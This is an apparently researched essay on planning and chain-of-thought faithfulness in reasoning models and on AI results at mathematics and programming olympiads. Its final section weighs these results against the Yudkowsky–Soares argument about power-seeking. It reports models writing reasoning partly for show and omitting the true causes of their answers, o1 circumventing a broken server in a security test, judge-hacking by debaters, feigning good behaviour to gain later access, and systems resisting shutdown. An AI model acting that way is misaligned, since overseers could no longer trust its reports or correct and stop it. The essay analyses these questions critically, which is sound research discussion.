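Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles where the network abandons a correct move, to see whether its look-ahead had failed or been overridden. The paper concludes that learned habits can override look-ahead, so a network may compute a good plan and not follow it.

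In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planning program. They used probes to find plans in the network's hidden states, watched the plans form, and altered them to confirm that the plans affected its moves. The network's way of forming plans resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

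The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra test-time compute. Sokoban is a useful comparison for the olympiad models because it shows that reinforcement learning can produce a planner that nobody programmed. But a Sokoban board is small and its rules are fixed, so researchers can probe for a particular box on a particular square. It is much less clear what to probe for in the hidden states of a model halfway through a proof.

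### Choosing the rhyme first

The best-known evidence from a language model concerns poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Patterns representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. The "rabbit" pattern also made the word "like" more probable earlier in the line, which is backward planning. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the earlier wording to fit.

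They then inserted either "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem about moonlight originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted it continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They tested where the insertion had to be made in one poem, and it worked only at the line break.

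This is strong evidence that the model can plan, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Smaller open models plan less. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Of the five sizes whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. When a model had chosen the wrong article, boosting the internal pattern for the planned word made "an" much more likely, so the pattern affected the choice.

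The same models did worse with couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than those written before the change, so the models had planned forwards to a rhyme without working backwards from it to choose the words in between.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probes alone can mislead, because they can detect information that a model barely uses. In the largest model they tested from each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models got the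 rhyme from the last word of the first line instead.

By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models, some with as few as 1 billion parameters. The studies probably disagree partly because they define planning differently. *What's the plan?* counts a representation of some property of a future word as forward planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen look for a specific word or concept. All of these studies concern targets only a few words away, while a proof can run to several pages.

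The olympiad models may plan further ahead than these models do. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more than ordinary training on text, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In ordinary training it always continues from the correct earlier words, so a badly chosen word doesn't affect its later predictions. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

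### Reasoning models and mathematics

The hidden states of reasoning models contain information about whether the intermediate answers in a chain of thought are correct. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes to predict this from the hidden states. The probes were accurate and well calibrated (their confidence matched how often they were right). But the models often kept checking answers that were already correct, so they evidently didn't make full use of this information.

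Judging the current answer is one part of search, though it isn't look-ahead. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can depend on such a judgment. They trained a model on Countdown with DeepSeek-R1's method and looked for the components it used to check its answers. Disabling as few as three attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, could stop the checking. They found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model.

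The most direct test of how far ahead these models look is *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which probed models throughout their chains of thought on 12 kinds of task, including three sets of mathematics problems. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe predicted the answer no better than chance until just before the model counted the last digit, and with about 97% accuracy right after.

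On easier questions, a probe could sometimes roughly predict the answer from the hidden states at the start, but it was less accurate than the model itself when told to answer immediately. Xu, Yu and their colleagues interpret these early signals as pattern-matching. The hidden states at the start also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, except in tasks where it could be inferred from the length of the question.

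These results fit a model that works out its steps as it goes, but they don't rule out the model choosing a method in advance. Someone can decide to count every digit without knowing the total, and a mathematician can decide to try induction without knowing whether it will work. A probe for the final answer would not detect either plan. The mathematics problems were also multiple-choice, so none of the tests involved writing a proof.

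*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) sorts passages of mathematical reasoning by the stages in George Pólya's *How to Solve It* and finds that hidden states reflect which kind of operation the model is carrying out. This shows that the network represents its current operation, but doesn't establish that it plans later ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) intervenes on individual hidden states in written reasoning to test whether they can lead the model to a correct answer. As the title suggests, the network can hold useful information about a solution even when the written reasoning goes wrong.

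### How much fits into one forward pass

The network's structure is another reason to expect long plans to appear in the text. Each layer can use only what lower layers produced, whether in the current forward pass or in earlier ones. Only the token the model writes gets from the top layer back to the bottom, so a calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can hold has to pass through the text.

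Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can manage without writing anything down in *The Depth Ceiling*. They used a star-shaped graph, in which several equally long branches leave a central point. The model gets a list of the links and the endpoint of one branch, and has to name the first point after the centre on that branch. Suppose the centre is S, the links are S–4, 4–9, 9–2, S–7, 7–1 and 1–5, and the endpoint is 5. The solver traces 5 back to 1, then 7, then S, so the answer is 7. Longer branches need more steps, and nothing near the centre reveals which branch is right.

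| Model and condition | Most steps without writing |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown a few examples, with its reasoning turned off | 7 |

A model counted as successful if it did detectably better than guessing. Some models trained on five-step problems also succeeded on problems of up to eight steps in testing, although training directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems failed. But models trained to write out the route solved twenty-step problems, the longest anyone tried, after only 20 training updates.

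This supports the argument that models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems, but the limit of seven or eight steps isn't fixed. In earlier research that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis discuss, small networks learned to handle at least 15 steps without writing them out when their training mixed easy and hard problems. Discovering the method during training seems to be harder than carrying it out. GPT-5.4 also dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

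Even with a limit of seven steps, the model could do a lot of hidden work in a long solution. It runs a new forward pass for every token, so several unwritten steps could come between one line of a proof and the next. It couldn't work through a whole olympiad proof this way, but it might well reject an unpromising substitution without mentioning it.

### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

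The structural argument shows that long calculations have to pass through the text, but not that the text describes them accurately. One reason Anthropic gave for studying Claude's internals is that there are limits to what one can learn just by talking to a model.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to do it. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the example tells us less about reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

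Chains of thought can also mislead. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) summarises earlier studies showing that models can leave out the true causes of their decisions, both when experimenters deliberately influence those decisions and in ordinary use. Anthropic's research includes such an example from mathematics. A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* described it as a special case of planning ahead, in which Claude decides what number the calculation should reach and then finds steps that lead there. The same ability to work backwards from a goal could therefore help a model find a proof or make up a justification.

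Boppana and colleagues tested when the written reasoning matters. They stopped two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, at various points in their chains of thought and predicted the final answer in three ways: using a probe, making the model answer immediately, and having another language model read the text so far. If the first two methods predict the answer well before the third does, the model has probably already reached it and is continuing to write as though it hadn't.

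This happened often on MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests the model was working out the answer as it wrote. On the researchers' measure of the mismatch, where zero means the text keeps pace with the hidden state, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS's scores were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have been for show.

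Phrases that signal backtracking or a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe showed a large change in the model's leaning. This is good evidence that such phrases tend to reflect real uncertainty. However, the researchers got inconsistent results when they checked whether the phrases came at the same moment as the change.

Olympiad problems are presumably more like GPQA-Diamond than MMLU, since a model rarely has the proof before it starts reasoning. Much of the reasoning in a gold-level chain of thought therefore likely contributes to finding the proof. But both benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so the comparison may not hold for proofs.

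### The style of OpenAI's proofs

OpenAI's 2025 proofs can look as if they show the model thinking. Alexander Wei apologised for their "distinct style" when he released them. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Ernest Davis compared them to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who "mutters reassurances" about being on the right track. He found Google DeepMind's proofs smooth enough to go into a textbook with little editing. He said the same of every earlier language model's proofs, whether correct or not, so a polished style is not evidence of sound reasoning.

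Readers of *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* noticed that many sentences in OpenAI's proofs were clipped and not fully grammatical, and suggested several explanations. Reinforcement learning may have favoured short text, as it seems to have done in other models' chains of thought. The automatic grader may have rewarded this style, since it probably scored the whole proof. Or OpenAI may not have trained the experimental model to write answers that people enjoy reading. A commenter on *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* noted that DeepSeek had complained of "poor readability" in R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone.

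These explanations are all about training. The proofs' style is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's training rewarded correctness much more than presentation, but much weaker evidence of how the model found them. The proofs may resemble the unpublished chain of thought in style, but they don't show which approaches the model tried and dropped.

The reassurances also don't show that the model was checking its work. They might accompany a real internal check, like the one Lee and colleagues found, or they might be a verbal habit from training. Someone with access to the model could test this by probing its confidence at each reassurance, then disabling any components that do the checking to see whether the proofs get worse. OpenAI hasn't released the model, but outside researchers could try the experiment on DeepSeekMath-V2, a released model that has reached the same score.

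## Did the same models succeed at programming contests?

OpenAI entered its mathematical-olympiad model, unmodified, as part of a group of models that reached a gold-level score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. In September 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals, where university teams compete, but neither company has said that it used its olympiad model there. The programming systems also had an advantage over the olympiad models, because a computer can test whether a program works by running it.

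### How the contests work

In both contests, the organisers run each submitted program on hidden test cases with limits on time and memory. A program that tries every possibility is often correct but far too slow for large inputs, so most of the difficulty is finding a faster method.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the IOI's rules. Contestants work alone in two five-hour sessions of three problems each. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks with easier or harder inputs, so a correct but slow program can still earn some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. About one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal.

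ICPC teams have three members, who share one computer for five hours. The 2025 final had 12 problems, and a team got credit for a problem only if its program passed every test. Total time decides ties, with 20 minutes added for each wrong submission on a problem the team later solves. The top four teams win gold.

### The 2025 results

OpenAI's IOI system came sixth when ranked against the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). At the ICPC, OpenAI solved all 12 problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the standings on CPHOF, an archive of programming contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an official judge evaluated OpenAI's programs alongside the human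 entries.

Google DeepMind's system solved ten problems, eight of them within 45 minutes. Lin and Cheng (2025) calculate in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the system's total time would have put it second among the university teams.

| | OpenAI, IOI | OpenAI, ICPC | Google DeepMind, ICPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Several general reasoning models | GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model | An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
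| Was it the olympiad model? | Yes, for the best of the group | Not stated | Not stated, though the work "builds directly" on the olympiad result |
| Training for the contest | None, according to OpenAI | None, according to OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on very hard coding problems |
| Parallel attempts | Number not disclosed | Number not disclosed | Several agents, number not disclosed |
| Choice of submissions | Another model and a basic heuristic | The experimental model | Agents revised their programs using all attempts; the final choice is not disclosed |

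The "yes" in the first column comes from Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said the team had tested the olympiad model widely and found that it excelled at programming as well as mathematics.

OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison, said that GPT-5 solved 11 problems at the ICPC and the experimental model solved the last and hardest. The first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. GPT-5 was a commercial product, and according to The Decoder, Alexander Wei had said in July that it was unrelated to the olympiad model. So whatever was new in the olympiad model evidently wasn't needed to write programs that solved as many problems as the best human team. GPT-5 did have help, since the experimental model chose which programs to submit.

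Jerry Tworek said that the olympiad score, the ChatGPT agent and that week's programming result came from one reinforcement learning system. The programming result was second place in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. Tworek also said that the agent ran on an earlier version of the system with an older base model, so the three shared a training method but did not all use the same trained network. Pachocki (2025), OpenAI's chief scientist, likewise credited the company's contest results to "a family of general reasoning models".

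A general model can also practise on thousands of old contest problems and still have "no contest-specific training", in the sense that nobody prepared it for a particular contest. OpenAI hasn't said how much of this practice its models had.

Google DeepMind described its programming system in more detail than its olympiad system. Several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests in a terminal, and then revise their work using all the attempts. The system therefore improves solutions rather than selecting from finished ones. Lalit Jain, Jieming Mao and Vincent Cohen-Addad worked on both projects, so the olympiad system may have been organised similarly. But that system had no tools, so any feedback on its proofs had to come from a model. The contest's organisers, like the olympiad's, confirmed the submitted solutions but didn't examine the system.

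### What running a program adds

Gemini solved one ICPC problem, Problem C, that defeated every university team. Liquid flows through a network of ducts into reservoirs, and each duct can be open, closed or partly open. The task is to set the ducts so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible. There are infinitely many settings, so a program can't try them all. Lin and Cheng describe Gemini's solution in these steps:

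1. Give each reservoir a priority, a number for how much it matters compared with the others.
2. For any fixed set of priorities, find the best duct setting by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller parts of the problem.
3. Use the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to turn the original problem into a search for the priorities under which the best flow is most constrained.
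4. Find those priorities by ternary search. The quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl, so comparing two points shows which end of the range can't contain the lowest point. The program discards that end and repeats.

The third step is a mathematical idea that could appear in an olympiad proof, where Gemini would have had to show that the theorem applies and that the bowl shape is real. At the ICPC, it needed only a program that gave the right outputs. A contestant can submit a program based on an unproved hunch, and the tests will usually reject it if the hunch is wrong.

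Tests are a weaker check than Lean because they cover only particular inputs. But in these contests, a program that passes all the tests counts as a solution. A system writing prose proofs has no comparable check.

The contest judge's replies are useful too. At the IOI, a program that scores on the first three subtasks and fails the fourth is probably correct but too slow, or it may mishandle some special case. Ficek and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, built a procedure called GenCorrect around these replies:

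1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem.
2. The scaffold discards those that don't compile and picks ten that differ as much as possible.
3. It submits the ten and records the best score so far on each subtask.
4. The model writes 200 more programs, given those scores and three of the earlier programs.
5. The scaffold repeats this for up to five rounds, which uses up the IOI's 50 submissions.

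The team tried it on the 2025 problems with two models, averaging five runs. The smaller model uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and the larger uses 55 billion of its 550 billion.

| | IOI score, round 1 | IOI score, round 5 | ICPC problems, round 1 | ICPC problems, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 360.6 | 468.2 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| Larger model | 343.9 | 502.0 | 9.0 | 9.6 |

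Gold required 438.3 points at the IOI and nine solved problems at the ICPC. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the ICPC results levelled off sooner than the IOI results because the ICPC judge returns only pass or fail. It's also possible that the remaining ICPC problems were too hard.

The IOI gains don't all come from feedback, because each round also adds 200 programs and ten submissions. If the larger model could have submitted all 200 programs from one batch generated without feedback, it would have scored about 505, almost the same as after five rounds. The smaller model would have scored 461. Feedback may therefore have helped the models mainly to find good programs within the submission limit, and less to solve problems they couldn't otherwise solve.

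### Hand-designed rules and learned habits

OpenAI had entered the IOI a year earlier with a much more elaborate scaffold. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares that system, o1-ioi, with o3, a later reasoning model that ran without most of the scaffold. The comparison is evidence about whether a model can learn to do for itself what programmers had built the scaffold to do.

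The team gave o1-ioi extra reinforcement learning on programming, then designed a procedure to choose its submissions. The procedure treated each subtask as a separate problem and sampled 10,000 programs for it. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and others to check that those inputs were valid. The procedure ran every candidate on the inputs and clustered programs with identical outputs. It ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function and the programs' failures on tests, then submitted programs from the highest-ranked clusters, starting with the hardest subtask. The team had tuned the ranking weights on earlier years' problems.

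At the 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing its fifty submissions at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection rules added nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362.14, just above the gold cutoff of about 360. It had therefore generated enough good programs to win gold, but its selection rules didn't pick enough of them.

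El-Kishky and colleagues later ran o3 on the same problems. They gave it each problem whole, sampled 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64.

The team's explanation is that o3 had learned to test its own work. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, brute-force program that was far too slow for the contest but simple enough to trust on small inputs. In one example, o3 generated random strings of up to four letters, ran both programs on them and compared the answers. Any mismatch would have revealed a mistake in one of them, most likely the fast one. These checks did part of what the scaffold's generated tests had done for o1-ioi. Nobody had told o3 to run them, and according to the team, the habit emerged from reinforcement learning.

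That is a good example of a search procedure moving from a program into a model's chain of thought. The scores are weaker evidence of how much the habit helped, because the comparison changed both the model and the selection rule. o3 had more training and wrote better programs, and it might have scored even higher with the old rules. The team also ran it after the contest, though on problems newer than its training data. It still used a scaffold, with a thousand samples and a selection rule that people had chosen.

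The rule itself doesn't explain o3's score. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar rule on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, using the 2025 problems. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning earned 277 points, while choosing at random earned 300. An elaborate hand-designed selection procedure raised the score to 447. This model therefore still gained about 150 points from such a procedure eight months after OpenAI had described doing without one.

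OpenAI's entries got simpler. Its 2025 IOI scaffold only selected among the models' programs, and Rohaninejad said the ICPC system had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". Brown suggested that by 2026 the model alone might outperform any scaffold the team could devise.

### Open systems

Samadi and colleagues scored 447 points, the first gold-level IOI score with an open model. Their method, GenCluster, samples 5,000 programs per subtask and clusters them by output, as o1-ioi's scaffold did. It then runs a tournament in which the model compares one program from each cluster with programs from ten others. It submits programs from the clusters that win most often. With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, the method scored 332.

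Five months later Yang and colleagues reached gold level in programming with Nemotron-Cascade 2, the small open model that had also reached it on the 2025 mathematics problems. The model scored 439.28 at the IOI, less than a point above the cutoff, and solved ten of the 12 ICPC problems. They name one earlier open model with gold-level results in both olympiads, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Both cases show that a single set of weights can reach this level in both proofs and programming.

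### The 2026 contests

Ficek and colleagues ran their system live during the 2026 IOI, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold cutoff was 361.12, and the winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The run used up to 760 chips at once. It kept to the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it was unofficial and the organisers didn't supervise it.

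Unlike OpenAI in 2025, Nvidia prepared specifically for the contest. The team trained its large model on solutions written by GLM-5.2, a stronger model, and expanded the last round to 1,000 programs per problem. It also compressed the model to run 3.7 times as fast. Compression lowered the model's single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, but let the team make more attempts. The preparation may not have mattered much. In five later runs on the 2026 problems, the standard GenCorrect procedure averaged 521.7 and once reached 545.8.

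OpenAI's strongest 2026 result came at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, where it won both divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) notes that the company's models hadn't been good enough for the algorithm division the year before. This time OpenAI solved all five problems there and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

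The system had submitted several failed attempts at two of the problems by the two-hour mark. It solved one after about three hours and the other later. Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten OpenAI in the 2025 heuristic division, observed that AI used to either solve a problem quickly or make no progress, and that this is no longer the case. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more test-time compute. That fits Brown's prediction that scaffolds would become simpler, though the system still used one.

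By late October, two public models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark of informatics-olympiad problems.

### A general skill, or similar training on similar tasks?

OpenAI presented its results as evidence of general reasoning. The strongest support is that its olympiad model, unchanged, was also its best at the IOI, which would be unlikely for a system narrowly tuned to write proofs. OpenAI's earlier models also improved outside contests as it trained them with more reinforcement learning. El-Kishky and colleagues report that o3 did 22.8% better than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects.

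But success in two subjects shows transfer only if the model trained on just one of them, and none of these models is known to have done so. Tworek described the olympiad model as a general-purpose base model with further training, and his shared reinforcement learning system had also produced a programming result that week, so the model very likely trained on code. Nemotron-Cascade 2 also trained on several domains.

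The tasks are also alike, since olympiad and programming contest problems are both short, precisely stated and known to have a solution that a talented person can find in a few hours. Many use the same combinatorics and number theory, and the reasoning can be similar, as in Problem C.

GPT-5's results show that a model can do much better in one kind of contest than in another. It solved 11 ICPC problems but fell short of a bronze medal on the 2025 mathematics problems when it chose among its own proofs. Much of that gap may come from checking, since GPT-5 could test its programs by running them, and Huang and Yang's loop was enough to bring its proofs to gold level. If so, GPT-5 had most of the ability needed for both contests but was much worse at noticing errors in prose than in code.

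Nvidia's work suggests how much specialised practice matters. For the 2026 contests, Moshkov and colleagues made mathematics specialists from Nemotron 3 Ultra, while Ficek and colleagues separately made programming specialists from the same family of models. In the 2025 tests, training on reasoning about contest problems raised the small model's single-attempt IOI score from 21.7% to 46.7%, but the large model's only from 45.5% to 50.7%, because the large model had already learned most of what it needed in its general training. Moshkov and colleagues released their mathematics specialists, so other researchers could test directly whether mathematics training transfers to programming by comparing the specialists with the original general model on programming problems.

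Some of the people involved were cautious about how far the results generalized. Tworek wrote that the olympiad model would "obviously not fix all the limitations" of current language models. Ashvin Nair, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed the results on the Latent Space podcast in a segment titled "IOI Gold Doesn't Mean AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He wants to bring the whole process of software engineering into reinforcement learning, including reading logs and debugging. There would be little need for this if skill at contest problems carried over to the rest of the job.

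The evidence is consistent with a skill that applies across well-defined problems and improves with practice on problems of the same kind. AtCoder's heuristic division widens the range of problems a little, because its tasks have no single right answer, though a program still computes the score. Programming contests are poor evidence that the same methods will work on tasks that are hard to check, since programs are easier to check than proofs.

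## Do the results support the claim that hard problems require planning towards outcomes?

The results modestly support the idea that solving hard problems takes some kind of planning, but they are weak evidence about planning towards outcomes in the world. A model can plan a proof by dropping an approach that fails and trying another. But the argument about AI risk concerns systems that steer events and, in its most worrying form, systems that keep the same aim from one task to the next, and the olympiad did not test for either.

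### The claim and its premises

The argument's best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the argument in a series of online chats with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who doubted that intelligence and goal-seeking are as closely linked as Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument, because he had tailored them to Ngo's questions.

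Yudkowsky described the problems he had in mind as searches for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. For a plan, the input is a series of actions and the result is what then happens in the world. He thought finding such inputs takes much the same kind of thinking whatever the goal is. He compared this to how a system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common.

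Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer, but said that someone could get a plan for the real situation by describing it to the unchanged system. He thought "the work you're trying to do" makes planning consequentialist, whatever kind of system does it. In their next conversation, they discussed this as "navigating a path through time", which Yudkowsky thought people often do without consciously considering consequences.

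In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares made the related claim that a system able to carry out long tasks, such as new kinds of large engineering project, will also behave as though it wants something. By "wanting" he means only that it "keeps reorienting towards some target" when obstacles get in the way. In his example, people would not normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever mechanism caused this behaviour.

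Soares added that the target needn't be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to want good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised Yudkowsky's side of the debate in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). His summary and Soares's post together give roughly this argument:

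1. Some problems are too hard for a long list of shallow rules. Solving them takes predicting where different options lead and finding ways around obstacles.
2. Developers keep training for success on harder problems, so training will eventually produce systems that think this way.
3. This way of thinking is general, so a system that can use it to reach one target is close to being able to use it for others.
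4. Training rewards success but doesn't determine which target the system ends up pursuing.
5. Most targets are easier to reach for a system that has power and that nobody can switch off.
6. By default, therefore, a capable enough system will seek power and resist being shut down.

The olympiad results provide evidence about whether hard problems require planning towards outcomes, whether training produces such planning, and perhaps whether it is general. They provide almost no evidence about which goals a system ends up with or whether it would seek power, because the models had no tools and their only task was to write proofs.

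Yudkowsky and Soares restated their view in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They allow that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease with little more than good intuitions about drugs, but they expect that curing ageing would take a dogged, strategic AI. As a real example of such drive, they cite OpenAI's o1, which found a way around a broken server during a computer security test. They stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve generic puzzles, not to hack.

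*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, treats "wantlike" behaviour as a matter of degree. A thermostat shows a little of it and a digger wasp shows more, though one wasp repeated the same routine forty times when an entomologist kept moving her prey. A beaver may show more still, since it can probably learn to choose different twigs after finding a rotten one. Neither page mentions the olympiad, and it is unclear whether Yudkowsky or Soares has commented on the results elsewhere.

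### Planning a proof and planning in the world

Soares's argument depends on the world being large, only partly visible and full of surprises. A mathematics problem holds far fewer surprises. A model may meet an obstacle, such as a promising lemma that turns out to be false, but the rules never change and no opponent responds. Later events can't make a finished proof wrong, whereas a supplier's bankruptcy can ruin a plan to launch a product.

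A system can also pursue a goal within one task without having one that lasts across tasks. The table gives a real or invented example of each combination.

| | The target is a text | The target is an event in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Within one task | Giving up on induction and trying coordinates in order to finish a proof | Getting around a broken server in order to finish a security test |
| Across tasks | Working on the same favourite theorem whatever the user asks for | Behaving well in one task to gain access that will be useful in a later one |

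The olympiad could show only whether a model persists in finishing a proof. In the security test, o1 went further by acting on real computers, but it was still doing the task it had been given. The scenarios that most worry Yudkowsky and Soares involve a system that keeps pursuing its own goal when people give it new instructions or try to shut it down. Evidence that a model persists in finishing a proof goes only a small way towards showing that it would do this.

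### Did the models learn to persist?

The argument that the results support the claim is based on how the models learned to solve the problems. Reinforcement learning strengthens useful habits in reasoning models, such as checking and backtracking, which fits the premise that training on hard problems produces systems that work around obstacles.

A commenter on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans* had singled out this kind of training, calling it "RL-on-thoughts", while discussing a proposal to make AIs safer by having them debate each other. The commenter argued that debaters that learned to plan in this way would probably think of hacking the judge, and that debaters that didn't would be too weak to do anything decisive. Reasoning models support the idea that such training makes models much more capable, but the olympiad gave them no opportunity to do anything like hacking a judge.

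In 2021 Yudkowsky expected the most dangerous AI to be a system that operators could make more powerful by turning up a dial, as they could by making DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero search more deeply. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had no such dial. Reasoning models, including those that wrote the olympiad proofs, do have one, since they can use more test-time compute. One of his reasons for thinking that advanced AI wouldn't look like GPT-3 therefore no longer applies to language models.

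However, the five problems solved in 2025 are a poor test of whether hard problems need persistence, because even problem 3 could be solved with fairly natural substitutions. The harder 2026 problems are better evidence, since Nvidia's system had to persist through hundreds of failed proofs of the second one.

Much of that persistence came from the scaffold, as it did in Huang and Yang's loop. Yudkowsky had anticipated something like this. He told Ngo that "human math is very much about goals", because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He thought a mathematician built more like GPT-3 might work differently but would still need "some Alpha-Zero-like outer framework" to direct its search.

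Soares's warning about unintended targets has less force when a scaffold keeps the system working on a problem, because the programmer wrote the stopping rule and can read and change it. Nobody can do that with a goal spread through a network's parameters. The warning still applies to the models inside the scaffold, including any that judge the proofs.

The models' persistence was uneven and hardly resembled the stubborn removal of obstacles that Soares describes. Reasoning models often dropped promising approaches in the puzzle studies, and OpenAI's olympiad model gave up on problem 6 with "No answer".

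The olympiad model's "No answer" resembles, on a very small scale, a possibility raised in a review appended to Soares's post, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. The reviewer accepts that persistence and the ability to do long tasks go together, but points out that an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict. People are often like this. But a penalty for wrong proofs could also have produced "No answer", so the response isn't evidence that the model had any such motive.

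The results support the view that training on hard problems encourages persistence within a task. They don't establish that the problems required persistence, or that it would carry over to other tasks.

### Does a text count as an outcome?

The argument against this claim is that the gold-level models did difficult intellectual work without needing to prefer any state of the world. Ngo had suggested in 2021 that an AI trained to prove theorems could go far beyond human level without having goals about real-world outcomes. He argued that humans want power partly because their ancestors had to survive and compete, and that training on mathematics doesn't reward either. He also thought pattern recognition mattered much more in mathematics than in running a company, which takes motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods.

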